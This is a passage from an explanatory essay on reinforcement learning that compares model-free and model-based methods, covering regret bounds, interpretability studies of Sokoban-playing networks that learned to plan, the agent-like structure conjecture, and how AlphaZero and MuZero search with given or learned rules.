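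The designer also chooses the list of actions and sets up a reward. The reward may come directly from the world, as when a customer pays, or from a program that computes it from sensor readings. That program must be able to detect success, so it may contain facts about parcels and doorsteps even when the agent has none.

The agent needs a way to explore, or it may settle on the road and never learn how reliable the bridge is, like the courier who started out believing the bridge works half the time. The usual remedy, called *ε-greedy* exploration, is to pick a random action with some small probability ε. This works well for two routes but can fail badly in longer tasks. Suppose an agent has to make twenty correct choices in a row, with two options each time, and a single mistake forfeits the reward. Until it first succeeds, all its estimates are zero and it can only guess, so it needs about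 a million runs on average to get the reward once.

In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) replaced random exploration with optimism. Every estimate starts at the highest total reward an episode could bring, and each update adds a bonus proportional to 1/√t, where t is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Neglected actions keep high estimates, so the agent tries them. They also set the learning rate to (H+1)/(H+t), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For episodes of twenty steps, the twentieth update has a rate of about 0.53, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary average. Early updates rely on poor estimates of later states, and the higher rate makes their influence fade faster.

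Finally, the designer has to tolerate mistakes. A courier that takes a random route one morning in ten loses little, but in some environments an agent cannot try again after a mistake.

### Brooks's argument and mistakes that happen once

In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without Representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots do better without an internal description of their surroundings, because the world is its own best model. A map leaves things out and goes out of date, for example when someone moves a chair, whereas a sensor responds to the world as it is now. Brooks built robots without maps, using layers of simple behaviours, such as wandering and steering away from obstacles, that connected sensors to motors fairly directly.

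Brooks objected to a particular kind of model. A historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes the complaint that traditional AI expected an agent's representation of the world to correspond one-to-one with the world itself. Brooks later complained that critics often thought he was rejecting all representation.

The argument is convincing when the agent can sense what matters in time to respond and can recover from errors. It is much weaker for a robot at the top of a staircase, because a sensor can detect the edge but not what would happen if the robot rolled off. An engineer can program the robot to back away from edges, but she then relies on her own knowledge of falling, which amounts to a model even if the robot has none.

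A Q-learner without such a behaviour has to fall to learn that it should avoid the edge. If a fall has a reward of −100 and α is 0.5, one fall lowers the entry for that step from 0 to −50, which is enough to prevent a second fall if the robot survives the first. A fleet of robots with a shared table could learn from the loss of one robot, but if the table lists each staircase as a separate state, the fleet loses another robot at the next staircase. Optimistic exploration makes falls more likely, because it gives an untried step over the edge the highest possible estimate. The convergence theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the step over the edge.

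Designers can get around this by training the agent in a simulator, where falls do no damage. But someone has to program the rules of falling into the simulator, which puts the physics in the training software instead of the agent. Designers can also use records of past experience. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes this *offline* approach as a response to settings such as clinical trials and autonomous systems, where gathering new data is expensive or risky. The records need not cover every action in every state, since the learner only has to find one good policy. But they may not include any falls, or the actions that the best policy would take, and the learner cannot gather the missing evidence itself.

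Brooks was right that the world is the best source of information about the present. But when a mistake can't be undone, the agent needs to know what an action will do before taking it, and it can only learn this from a model or from somebody else's experience.

### The cost in experience in small worlds

Even where mistakes do little harm, an agent that learns without a model may make more of them. Theorists measure this by *regret*, here the total reward an agent loses while it learns, compared with the best policy. For an agent that takes T steps in total in an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Jin and colleagues show that no learning method can guarantee regret lower than the order of √(H²SAT). The best model-based methods achieve this rate. Their optimistic version of Q-learning achieves √(H³SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is larger by a factor of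 √H, so with episodes of 100 steps the guarantee allows ten times as much regret.

In return, Q-learning needs far less memory. It stores on the order of SAH numbers, while the model-based methods store on the order of S²AH, which is a thousand times as many in an environment with a thousand states.

The guarantee has a second term, though, of order √(H⁹S³A³), which dominates until T is large. In a tiny world with ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the main term exceeds it only after about 400 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues did not know whether this term reflects a real weakness of Q-learning or only their method of proof.

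Later work removed the factor of √H. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes UCB-Advantage, a model-free method whose regret matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. But according to Chen and colleagues, model-free methods reach that rate only after a large amount of initial experience, called the *burn-in*, while a model-based method achieves it with any amount of data. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a version of Q-learning whose burn-in grows only linearly with the numbers of states and actions. It is still unknown whether a model-free method can avoid the burn-in and still use less memory than a model-based one.

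Plain Q-learning needs more samples than the best methods, even when a simulator removes the need to explore. Chen and colleagues show that the number of samples it needs grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1−γ)³ for the model-based approach. That is a factor of 10 more when γ is 0.9 and 100 more when γ is 0.99. This bound is tight, since they give an environment with only four states and two actions in which plain Q-learning is that slow.

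A common explanation for this penalty is the "max" in the update rule. Suppose two routes are both worth 6, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 7 three times out of four and 5 otherwise, so it averages 6.5 and the agent overrates the state. The update rule then passes the error back to earlier states. With only one action per state, there is no maximum to take, and the penalty disappears. Jin and colleagues note that more elaborate variants of Q-learning come close to the model-based rate when they have a simulator.

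Watkins and Dayan warned in 1992 that a learner does badly at first if it plans with an estimated model and ignores the model's errors. Newer theory gives good reason to doubt this as a general objection to models, since model-based methods now have the strongest guarantees for small amounts of data. Chen and colleagues add that an agent can often reuse a learned model for a new task without gathering more data, as the courier with a model could when it recomputed its route after the customer introduced a charge.

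### Larger gaps in structured worlds

These results treat every state as unrelated to every other, but most environments have more structure, which a model can exploit. Suppose a state consists of twenty features with four possible values each, giving about a trillion states. If each feature depends only on the action, the time step and one feature of the previous state, then with two actions and twenty time steps, a model can describe all the transitions with 12,800 numbers.

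Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, proved that the gap can be exponential in such environments. They constructed a family of environments with episodes of H steps and a total reward of at most 1. A model-based learner that knows the family finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with H. For any model-free learner that uses far fewer than 2^H episodes (about a million when H is 20), there is an environment in the family where it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending with a policy more than 0.5 below the best.

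The result depends on what "model-free" means. Sun and colleagues use the term for a learner that cannot observe the state directly and sees only the scores that a given set of functions, such as candidate value functions, assign to the state. For example, a safe might have twenty switches, each with a light that shows whether it is in the right position. Someone who can see the lights can open the safe almost at once. If none of the scores depends on the lights, a learner that sees only the scores has to search about a million combinations.

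This definition fairly describes many algorithms that learn values or policies, but it does not cover everything called model-free. With a full table, the scores determine the state completely, so the definition excludes nothing and the exponential gap does not apply. Sun and colleagues also show that a richer set of functions can avoid the problem. The model-based learner needs a set of candidate models that contains the true one, which is a stronger assumption than having a set of value functions that contains the correct one. Sun and colleagues' theorem also concerns the number of episodes needed, not the amount of computation. Planning in these environments is NP-hard, so an agent might learn the rules quickly and still be unable to work out what to do.

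In linear control the gap is smaller but still substantial. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied systems of the form

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where x is a list of n state variables, x′ is its value at the next step, u is the control input, w is random noise, and A and B are matrices that the learner does not know. The cost depends on the squares of the states and inputs. One task is to estimate the long-run cost of a given controller from each state. The model-based method fits the system's dynamics to the data and computes the costs from them, while the model-free method estimates the costs directly. In a simple family of cases with long runs of data, the squared error grows as n² for the model-based method and at least as n³ for the model-free one. With ten state variables, the model-free method therefore needs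 roughly ten times as much data.

For finding a good controller, Tu and Recht compared the model-based approach with *policy gradient*, which tries random variations on a controller and shifts it towards those that worked. They chose cases in which policy gradient is certain to reach the best controller eventually. It still needed more data than the model-based approach, by several factors of the numbers of states and inputs, even with standard techniques for reducing noise in its updates.

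Researchers have since developed model-free methods that need less data. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) uses regression to estimate the matrices needed for its updates. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) cites another model-free method for which the amount of data needed grows only about as fast as 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. This result is compatible with Tu and Recht's gap, which concerns the number of variables rather than accuracy.

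Tu and Recht's comparison favours the model-based learner in one respect, because that learner correctly assumes that the systems are linear. If they were not, the fitted matrices would stay wrong no matter how much data the learner collected. Tu and Recht report a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more data but eventually perform better, because they are not limited by errors in a model.

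## Sokoban: a network trained without a model that learned to plan

An agent given no explicit model in model-free training may still learn an implicit one if predicting the results of its actions helps it earn reward. The clearest example so far is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A game of irreversible pushes

In Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent cannot pull, so a box in a corner can never be moved, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

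In the usual version, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, loses 0.01 for each step, and earns 10 for completing the level. Pursuing the reward for a single box can keep the agent from completing the level. Suppose a target lies at the entrance to a corridor, with a box right beside it, and the last box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto the target earns 1 at once, but it seals the corridor, so the agent can't earn the 10. The agent should first push the box out of the way.

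An agent with the rules of the game could find this out by trying both moves in its model, but a tabular Q-learner would have to fail on each new layout before learning it, as the robots did on the staircases.

### Better play after a pause

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with a model-free method. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward to come. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the estimate, and less likely when it leads to less. The network never has to predict what the board will look like next.

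The network's memory is laid out like the board. In the most studied version, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. The network makes three passes through all the layers, called *ticks*, before each move. The memory carries over from move to move, so a computation can continue while the agent walks.

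After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. A network with forward simulation built into its design solved 84 per cent. Guez and colleagues also made their agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute but no new information. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, as one would expect if it used the extra time to plan.

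They correctly describe the network as having no special structure for planning, but its grid-shaped memory builds in two facts about Sokoban's physics: what happens on a square depends mostly on nearby squares, and the same rules hold everywhere on the board. A similar network with a flat memory solved only 74 per cent of levels.

The pause is also weak evidence about what happens inside the network, because a large set of rules of thumb might take several ticks to settle on a move and would then benefit from a pause too.

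### Reading the plan from memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of the same design and looked for plans in its memory. They guessed that the network would keep track of two things for every square:

- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does

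Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The answers depend on what the agent will do later, so the board does not show them.

The researchers used *linear probes* to check whether the memory contains the answers. A probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers. It multiplies a square's 32 numbers by each answer's weights, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest total. They fitted the weights on recorded games, in which they could look up what the agent went on to do, and tested the probes on other games. A probe with only 160 weights cannot solve a level by itself, so if it picks the right answers, the network must have done most of the computation.

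The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer could be highly accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and rarely gives that answer for other squares. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four directions. Control probes that read the same square of the board, instead of the memory, scored 0 on three directions and 0.31 on the fourth. Controls that also read the eight surrounding squares scored only about 0.4. For the agent's own steps, probes on the third layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84.

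The plan seems to be a map of arrows rather than a list of moves. Probes trained to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead did only slightly better when reading the agent's memory than when reading the board.

Reading the map after every tick shows how a plan forms. Chains of arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, and several chains can grow at once. Early plans are often wrong. In one level, the first plan sent a box through a corridor where the agent could not have got behind it to push, and a longer route later replaced it. In others, two chains led to the same target until one switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go round it. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the plan only sometimes changed.

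The researchers also built levels with the corridor trap. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no pause when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to stand still for two steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three steps when it was fourteen. The maps show that longer corridors need a longer pause because a chain of arrows has to grow back from the far end to the entrance before the agent drops its plan to block the entrance.

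### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the memory and watched what the agent did. Adding a probe's 32 weights for "right" to a square's 32 numbers raises the probe's total for "right". If the network uses these numbers as the probe does, the agent should behave as if "right" were part of its plan.

They made 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path, which it normally took, or a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short path and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Random weights of similar size had the same effect in about 30 per cent of cases. Making the agent push a box the long way round was harder, and worked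 in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of cases in the three layers, against 32, 31 and 4 per cent with random weights.

These levels were simple and hand-made. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on standard hard levels, using a network they trained. Changing the planned direction of a box redirected it as intended in 49 per cent of cases. In 82 per cent, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obviously fatal push. Changing the agent's own planned steps had much less effect, with 7 and 21 per cent on the same two measures. The plan for the boxes evidently matters most, and it extends far ahead, since the probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

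Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Training had apparently taught it to do this to gain time for computing. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of these circles disappeared. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these networks often stood still instead of circling.

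### Predicted pushes and a search over routes

A map of intended pushes is not yet a world model, but to produce a workable map, the network must somehow use the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square right unless a wall blocks it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of this rule in the network's weights.

The researchers inspected all 96 *channels* of the memory by hand. A channel is one of the 32 numbers a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. They classed 59 channels as storing planned paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the proportion of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by about 10 per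 cent.

The weights that take the board as input place the first arrows beside boxes and targets. Other weights then extend these into chains. If a box will move right from one square, it will arrive on the next square to the right, so these weights raise the "right" value there too. Mirror-image weights extend chains backwards from the targets, and weaker ones turn corners. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a chain and erase it, so another route can grow. Where two routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

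Experiments support this account. When the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. When they cut the weights by which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed in the plan. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

The network therefore predicts future states only in part, though that is still enough to count as an implicit model. Its weights encode where a pushed box goes and what blocks it, and its memory holds the expected path of each box, but none of these studies found a representation of the whole board as it would look ten moves later.

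Whether the network also searches depends on what counts as a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not, because they could find no value attached to each candidate plan. The 2025 analysis found that a route's strength partly serves as a value, because obstacles weaken it and the network chooses the strongest route. The strength does not measure length, however, and the network usually chooses a short route because its chain connects first. This is a specialised search over routes that, unlike a chess program's, does not score whole predicted positions.

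A search that uses the exact rules can still solve more of the hardest levels. Guez and colleagues report that a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent of them in ten hours, while a larger version of their own network solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes.

It is less clear how often planning emerges this way. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks of the same design, and Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a network without recurrent memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in model-free networks that forage among predators. But Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well, because its rules are local and a search from both ends has obvious places to start. Networks trained on other tasks can also predict well with an incoherent model of the world.

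### The agent-like structure problem

A much more general conjecture, known as the *agent-like structure problem*, is that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The conjectured probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or optimises harder. If the conjecture is true, the Sokoban network is an example of a general rule.

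John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, set out what a proof would have to establish. It must concern the system's internal structure, so showing that the system behaves as if it had a model would not be enough. This excludes the good regulator theorem and any theorem that recovers a model from behaviour alone. The proof must show that the search process is a distinct part that receives a problem, returns a plan and otherwise interacts little with the rest of the system, and that the world model is also a distinct part, which the search can consult. It must also allow for facts the system cannot observe, so it cannot assume a fully observable Markov decision process.

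The Sokoban network is hard to classify by this standard. The same weights encode where a pushed box goes and extend the search, so there is no obvious boundary between a model and a planner.

One objection to the conjecture is that modelling and planning can always be entangled like this. Suppose a courier does not know how reliable the bridge is. It repeatedly draws a guess that fits its records and works out the bridge's expected advantage over the road if the guess is right. It adds that advantage to its preference for the bridge, then forgets the guess. A guess of 0.65 adds 0.5 to the preference and a guess of 0.75 adds 1.5. If the guesses average 0.7, the preference rises by 1 per round on average. The courier ends up choosing the bridge, as it would if it had stored the figure 0.7, but its memory never contains an overall estimate of the bridge's reliability.

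This is a good objection to the claim that every successful agent has a separate model, but Wentworth claims only that a model is very probable. He expected the proof to use compression, roughly the idea that one general model and search process take up less space than separate responses to every situation. The entangled courier also needs more computation, since it has to keep drawing guesses where another courier would look up one number. The critic who raised the objection granted that such designs generally do, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient designs must have a separate model.

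Other proposed counterexamples steer events without any apparent model. A program that exploits a software flaw can take over computers around the world, and a virus can make a whole population cough. Wentworth added the word "robustly" to the conjecture after a reader pointed out the gap, explaining that he had always intended it. The requirement excludes both examples, because a patch stops the program and immunity stops the virus. It also excludes the thermostat, which can hold a room's temperature against the weather but not against people determined to cool the room. Wentworth expected that many other counterexamples would work only under special conditions, and that a proof could set them aside as unlikely to arise by chance. He held that a proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but that a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks.

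Natural selection is harder to dismiss, because it is robust. An evolving virus can get round immunity, and a species can spread across a continent and transform it while adapting to each new obstacle. Selection tries each variant in the world, much as a Q-learner tries an action, without predicting how the variant will do. This holds even if one objects that DNA stores information about past environments and that selection is a very short-sighted search.

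Suppose a computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that gathered the most ore, and sends out variations on them. This system has no obvious model of the terrain. To make faster progress, an engineer could train a program on the robots' records to predict how well a new design would do, then use it to search for good designs before building any. The improved system has an explicit world model and search process, and it does the same job with fewer failed robots. This suggests that the conjecture is much more plausible for systems that have to succeed within a limited number of trials than for those that, like evolution, can fail millions of times.

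## AlphaZero and MuZero: rules supplied and rules learned

The Sokoban network had to develop its own way of planning. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero have planning built in, as a search through possible moves. AlphaZero searches using the exact rules of the game, supplied by its programmers. MuZero, which followed two years later, uses a very similar search but has to learn a substitute for the rules. Together they come close to a natural experiment on whether a planner's designer must supply the rules.

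### Searching with the exact rules

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. The search then examines possible continuations, one *simulation* at a time:

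1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already examined, choosing the move with the highest score at each position.
2. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree and asks the network for move probabilities and a value.
3. It uses this value to update the average value of every move on the path.

The score of a move, in the form that MuZero later used, is

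score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, and c is about 1.25. Suppose two moves have had 100 visits between them. The first has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69. The second has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 20 visits, so its score is 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74. The next simulation tries the second move, which has a lower average value but far fewer visits. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits when the search ends.

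AlphaZero needs the rules in this search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves there, and recognise and score finished games. Its programmers also used the rules to design the network's inputs and outputs. For example, the inputs include whether castling is still legal.

The program learned everything else by playing itself. After each game, training moved the network's values towards the result and its move probabilities towards the share of visits the search had given each move. In chess this took 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. Both programs had the exact rules, so AlphaZero's advantage must have come from judging positions better and choosing better lines to examine. Silver and colleagues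 trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Searching with a learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules from all three parts of the search. MuZero uses three learned functions instead:

- The *representation* function h turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers.
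- The *dynamics* function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction* function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

Suppose MuZero is evaluating a knight move. It first computes s⁰ = h(board). Then g(s⁰, knight move) gives a reward r¹ and a new hidden state s¹, and f(s¹) gives move probabilities p¹ and a value v¹. To evaluate a reply, MuZero applies g again, to s¹ and the reply. AlphaZero would have moved the knight on an internal board by this point, but MuZero has only the numbers in s¹.

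Training uses recorded games. The program takes a position from a game, feeds the next five real moves to the dynamics function one after another, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened:

loss = Σ over k from 0 to 5 of [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

For each step k, the reward error compares rᵏ with the real reward k moves later. The value error compares vᵏ with the final result in board games, or with the rewards of the next several steps plus a later value estimate in video games. The policy error compares pᵏ with the share of search visits each move received at that point in the game. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The researchers left out the reward error for board games, which have no rewards before the end.

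MuZero's loss never compares a hidden state with the real board. The dynamics function could therefore represent chess in any way, or leave out parts of the board, as long as the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities were accurate.

The search also has no list of legal moves beyond the current position. It can in principle consider an illegal move, but the network quickly learns to give a very low probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search can also continue past checkmate, because the network learns to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

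### The results

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Another test in Go is better evidence that its learned model was good. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about a tenth of a second per move, then let it search for up to ten seconds. It gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. Longer searches should have helped MuZero less if errors had built up quickly in its model.

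The researchers also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, for which AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator. On a scale where random play scores 0 per cent and a human tester 100, its median score was 2,041 per cent and its mean 4,999 per cent. It beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free program, in 42 of the games. More search helped much less than in Go, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was less accurate for Atari.

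MuZero's developers also compared learning with and without a model in the game Ms. Pac-Man by training nearly the same network with Q-learning and no search. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score, about the same as R2D2's. In the main results, R2D2 averaged about 42,000 points in this game and MuZero about 243,000.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the Q-learning network also had no search and learned from different targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the search mattered most, by giving the network better moves to imitate. In the same game, MuZero learned well even with six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions. The model may therefore have been useful mainly for training the network, which by the end of training played many Atari games well without search.

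MuZero failed completely at some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. Rewards in that game are rare, and a model that learns only from rewards, values and search results has almost nothing to learn from until the agent finds a reward.

### What MuZero's designers still supplied

MuZero mastered chess with a search that did not use the rules, but its training games ran on software that contained them. At every real move, this software gave MuZero the list of legal moves, and at the end of the game it reported who had won. MuZero never had to discover that a king may not move into check, because the software never offered it such a move in an actual game.

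Its designers also built in less obvious knowledge. They described a chess move to the dynamics function by the square a piece leaves and the square it enters, and they gave the hidden state the same grid shape as the board. The network received the last eight positions for Go and shogi, but the last 100 for chess so that it could predict draws correctly. Chess allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and the designers had to know that rule to choose a suitable input.

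MuZero could practise as much as its computing power allowed. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, which re-analysed old games with its latest network, used 200 million frames, or about five weeks of play, and had a median score of 731 per cent. MuZero shows that an agent can plan without being given the rules, but like a Q-learner, it needs somewhere safe to practise.

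### Two rivers with the same model

MuZero's hidden states can be useful without resembling the board because a model is good enough if it gives the right values for the policies and rewards in question. This is the value equivalence principle described in the opening section. Grimm and colleagues wrote that it might explain the success of several programs, including MuZero.

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its correct long-run value, even if it gives wrong results when arbitrary numbers are used as the values of the next states. Many models can satisfy this condition even when the set contains every possible policy. Grimm and colleagues trained one such model of a small grid of rooms. It contained many diagonal moves that were impossible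 in the real grid, but the errors balanced out and every policy had the right value.

A simpler example shows how two physically different worlds can share a model. A trader on the west bank of a river can sell a cargo at home for 6 or send it across by boat. The current carries the boat to a northern landing in one world and a southern landing in the other. From either landing, a cart takes the cargo to market, where it sells for 10 one step later. With γ at 0.9, crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in both worlds.

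The trader's only choice is whether to cross. In the southern world, a model in which the current runs north therefore gives every policy its correct value. So does a model with no current and a single state called "far bank". Then the town starts to charge a toll of 5 at the south landing:

| World | Crossing, no toll | Crossing, with toll | Best choice with toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current runs north | 9 | 9 | cross |
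| Current runs south | 9 | 4.5 | sell at home |

If the current actually runs south, a trader whose model has it running north still computes 9 and sends the boat. A trader whose model has only a "far bank" cannot include the toll in the calculation, because the model doesn't distinguish the landings. More training on the old rewards and values would not have prevented either mistake, since both models already predicted those rewards and values perfectly.

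MuZero is tied to its reward even more closely, because its dynamics function also predicts the reward. Suppose chess changed so that forcing a stalemate counted as a win. AlphaZero's programmers could change the scoring rule in its simulator, and the search would immediately score every stalemate it reached correctly, although the network's values would be out of date until it was retrained. MuZero would have to play new games with stalemates before its search could score them correctly.

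Even with a fixed reward, MuZero's training doesn't guarantee a model good enough for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in a model is also the best in the real environment if the model gives correct values for all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. But when they analysed a simplified version of MuZero's loss, they could show only that it limits the model's error for the policy MuZero is currently following. An environment with ten states and two actions already has 1,024 deterministic policies, and if the model is wrong about only the best one, planning may miss it. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to predict their values too, which gave a small but significant improvement in Atari scores.

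### Moves the model has not seen

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how serious this problem is in practice. They trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, and play the Atari game Breakout. They gave the learned model a starting state and a sequence of actions, and compared the total reward it predicted with the total reward those actions earned.

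The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect a few steps ahead, but errors grew with the number of steps. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task) and found that the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

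He and colleagues then tested planning with the learned model. They replaced the network's value estimates with random continuations inside the model, so that the search would depend on the model's predictions. When they also made the search treat all actions as equally promising, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, though far less well than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the learned move probabilities, planning worked much better. It improved on the network's first choice of action in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

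The formula for a move's score shows how the probabilities help. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of only 0.01 and the search has not tried it. Its Q is 0, and after 800 simulations its score is still only about 0.36. A move already tried, with an average value of 0.6, always scores higher, so the search never tries the unlikely one. Skipping such moves mainly saves time in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search among actions like those in its training data, where the model is most accurate. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that searches guided by the learned probabilities had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones.

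The drawback is that the search rarely explores surprising ideas, which a planner with the true rules could safely examine. He et al. speculate that MuZero succeeds more because its model's structure helps the network represent values and policies well than because the model supports real planning. That seems plausible for their three tasks and much of Atari, but less so for Go, where MuZero benefited from searches a hundred times longer than those used in training.

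In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between board games and video games. They added a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the board or screen from a hidden state, and trained it together with MuZero on small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the reconstructions blurred after many predicted moves but broadly followed the real game, so the model had apparently learned most of the rules. In the Atari games, the reconstructions stayed close to the real screen for about five steps, as far ahead as the model was trained to predict, and then became much worse. Small moving objects, such as the ball in Pong, often blurred or vanished.

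These results may overstate the model's usual accuracy, because training with a decoder rewards it for preserving the whole board, which ordinary MuZero training does not directly reward. However, the extra training made little overall difference to how well the programs played. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) similarly reports that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate but did not change its behaviour in any important way. Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because the search averages over many predicted positions, which corrects many errors, although very large searches can still weaken its play.

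### Worlds with an element of chance

The original MuZero always predicts a single next hidden state, which suits chess but seems wrong for a world in which the same action can have different results. A model could instead give probabilities for several next states, but *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proved that MuZero's training method can make such a model worse.

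The courier's bridge, which earns 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, illustrates the problem. Suppose training draws one outcome from the model and one from the real world, and the loss is the squared difference between their values. The loss is then 100 when the outcomes differ and 0 when they match.

| Model's probability of success | Chance that the outcomes differ | Average loss | Average loss after correction |
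|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (true) | 0.42 | 42 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 30 | 30 |

The correct model has a higher uncorrected loss because its own predictions vary, so training favors the overconfident model, in which the bridge never fails. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating how much their values vary, and subtracting that variance from the loss. The variance is 21 for the correct model and 0 for the overconfident one, so subtracting it gives the correct model the lower loss.

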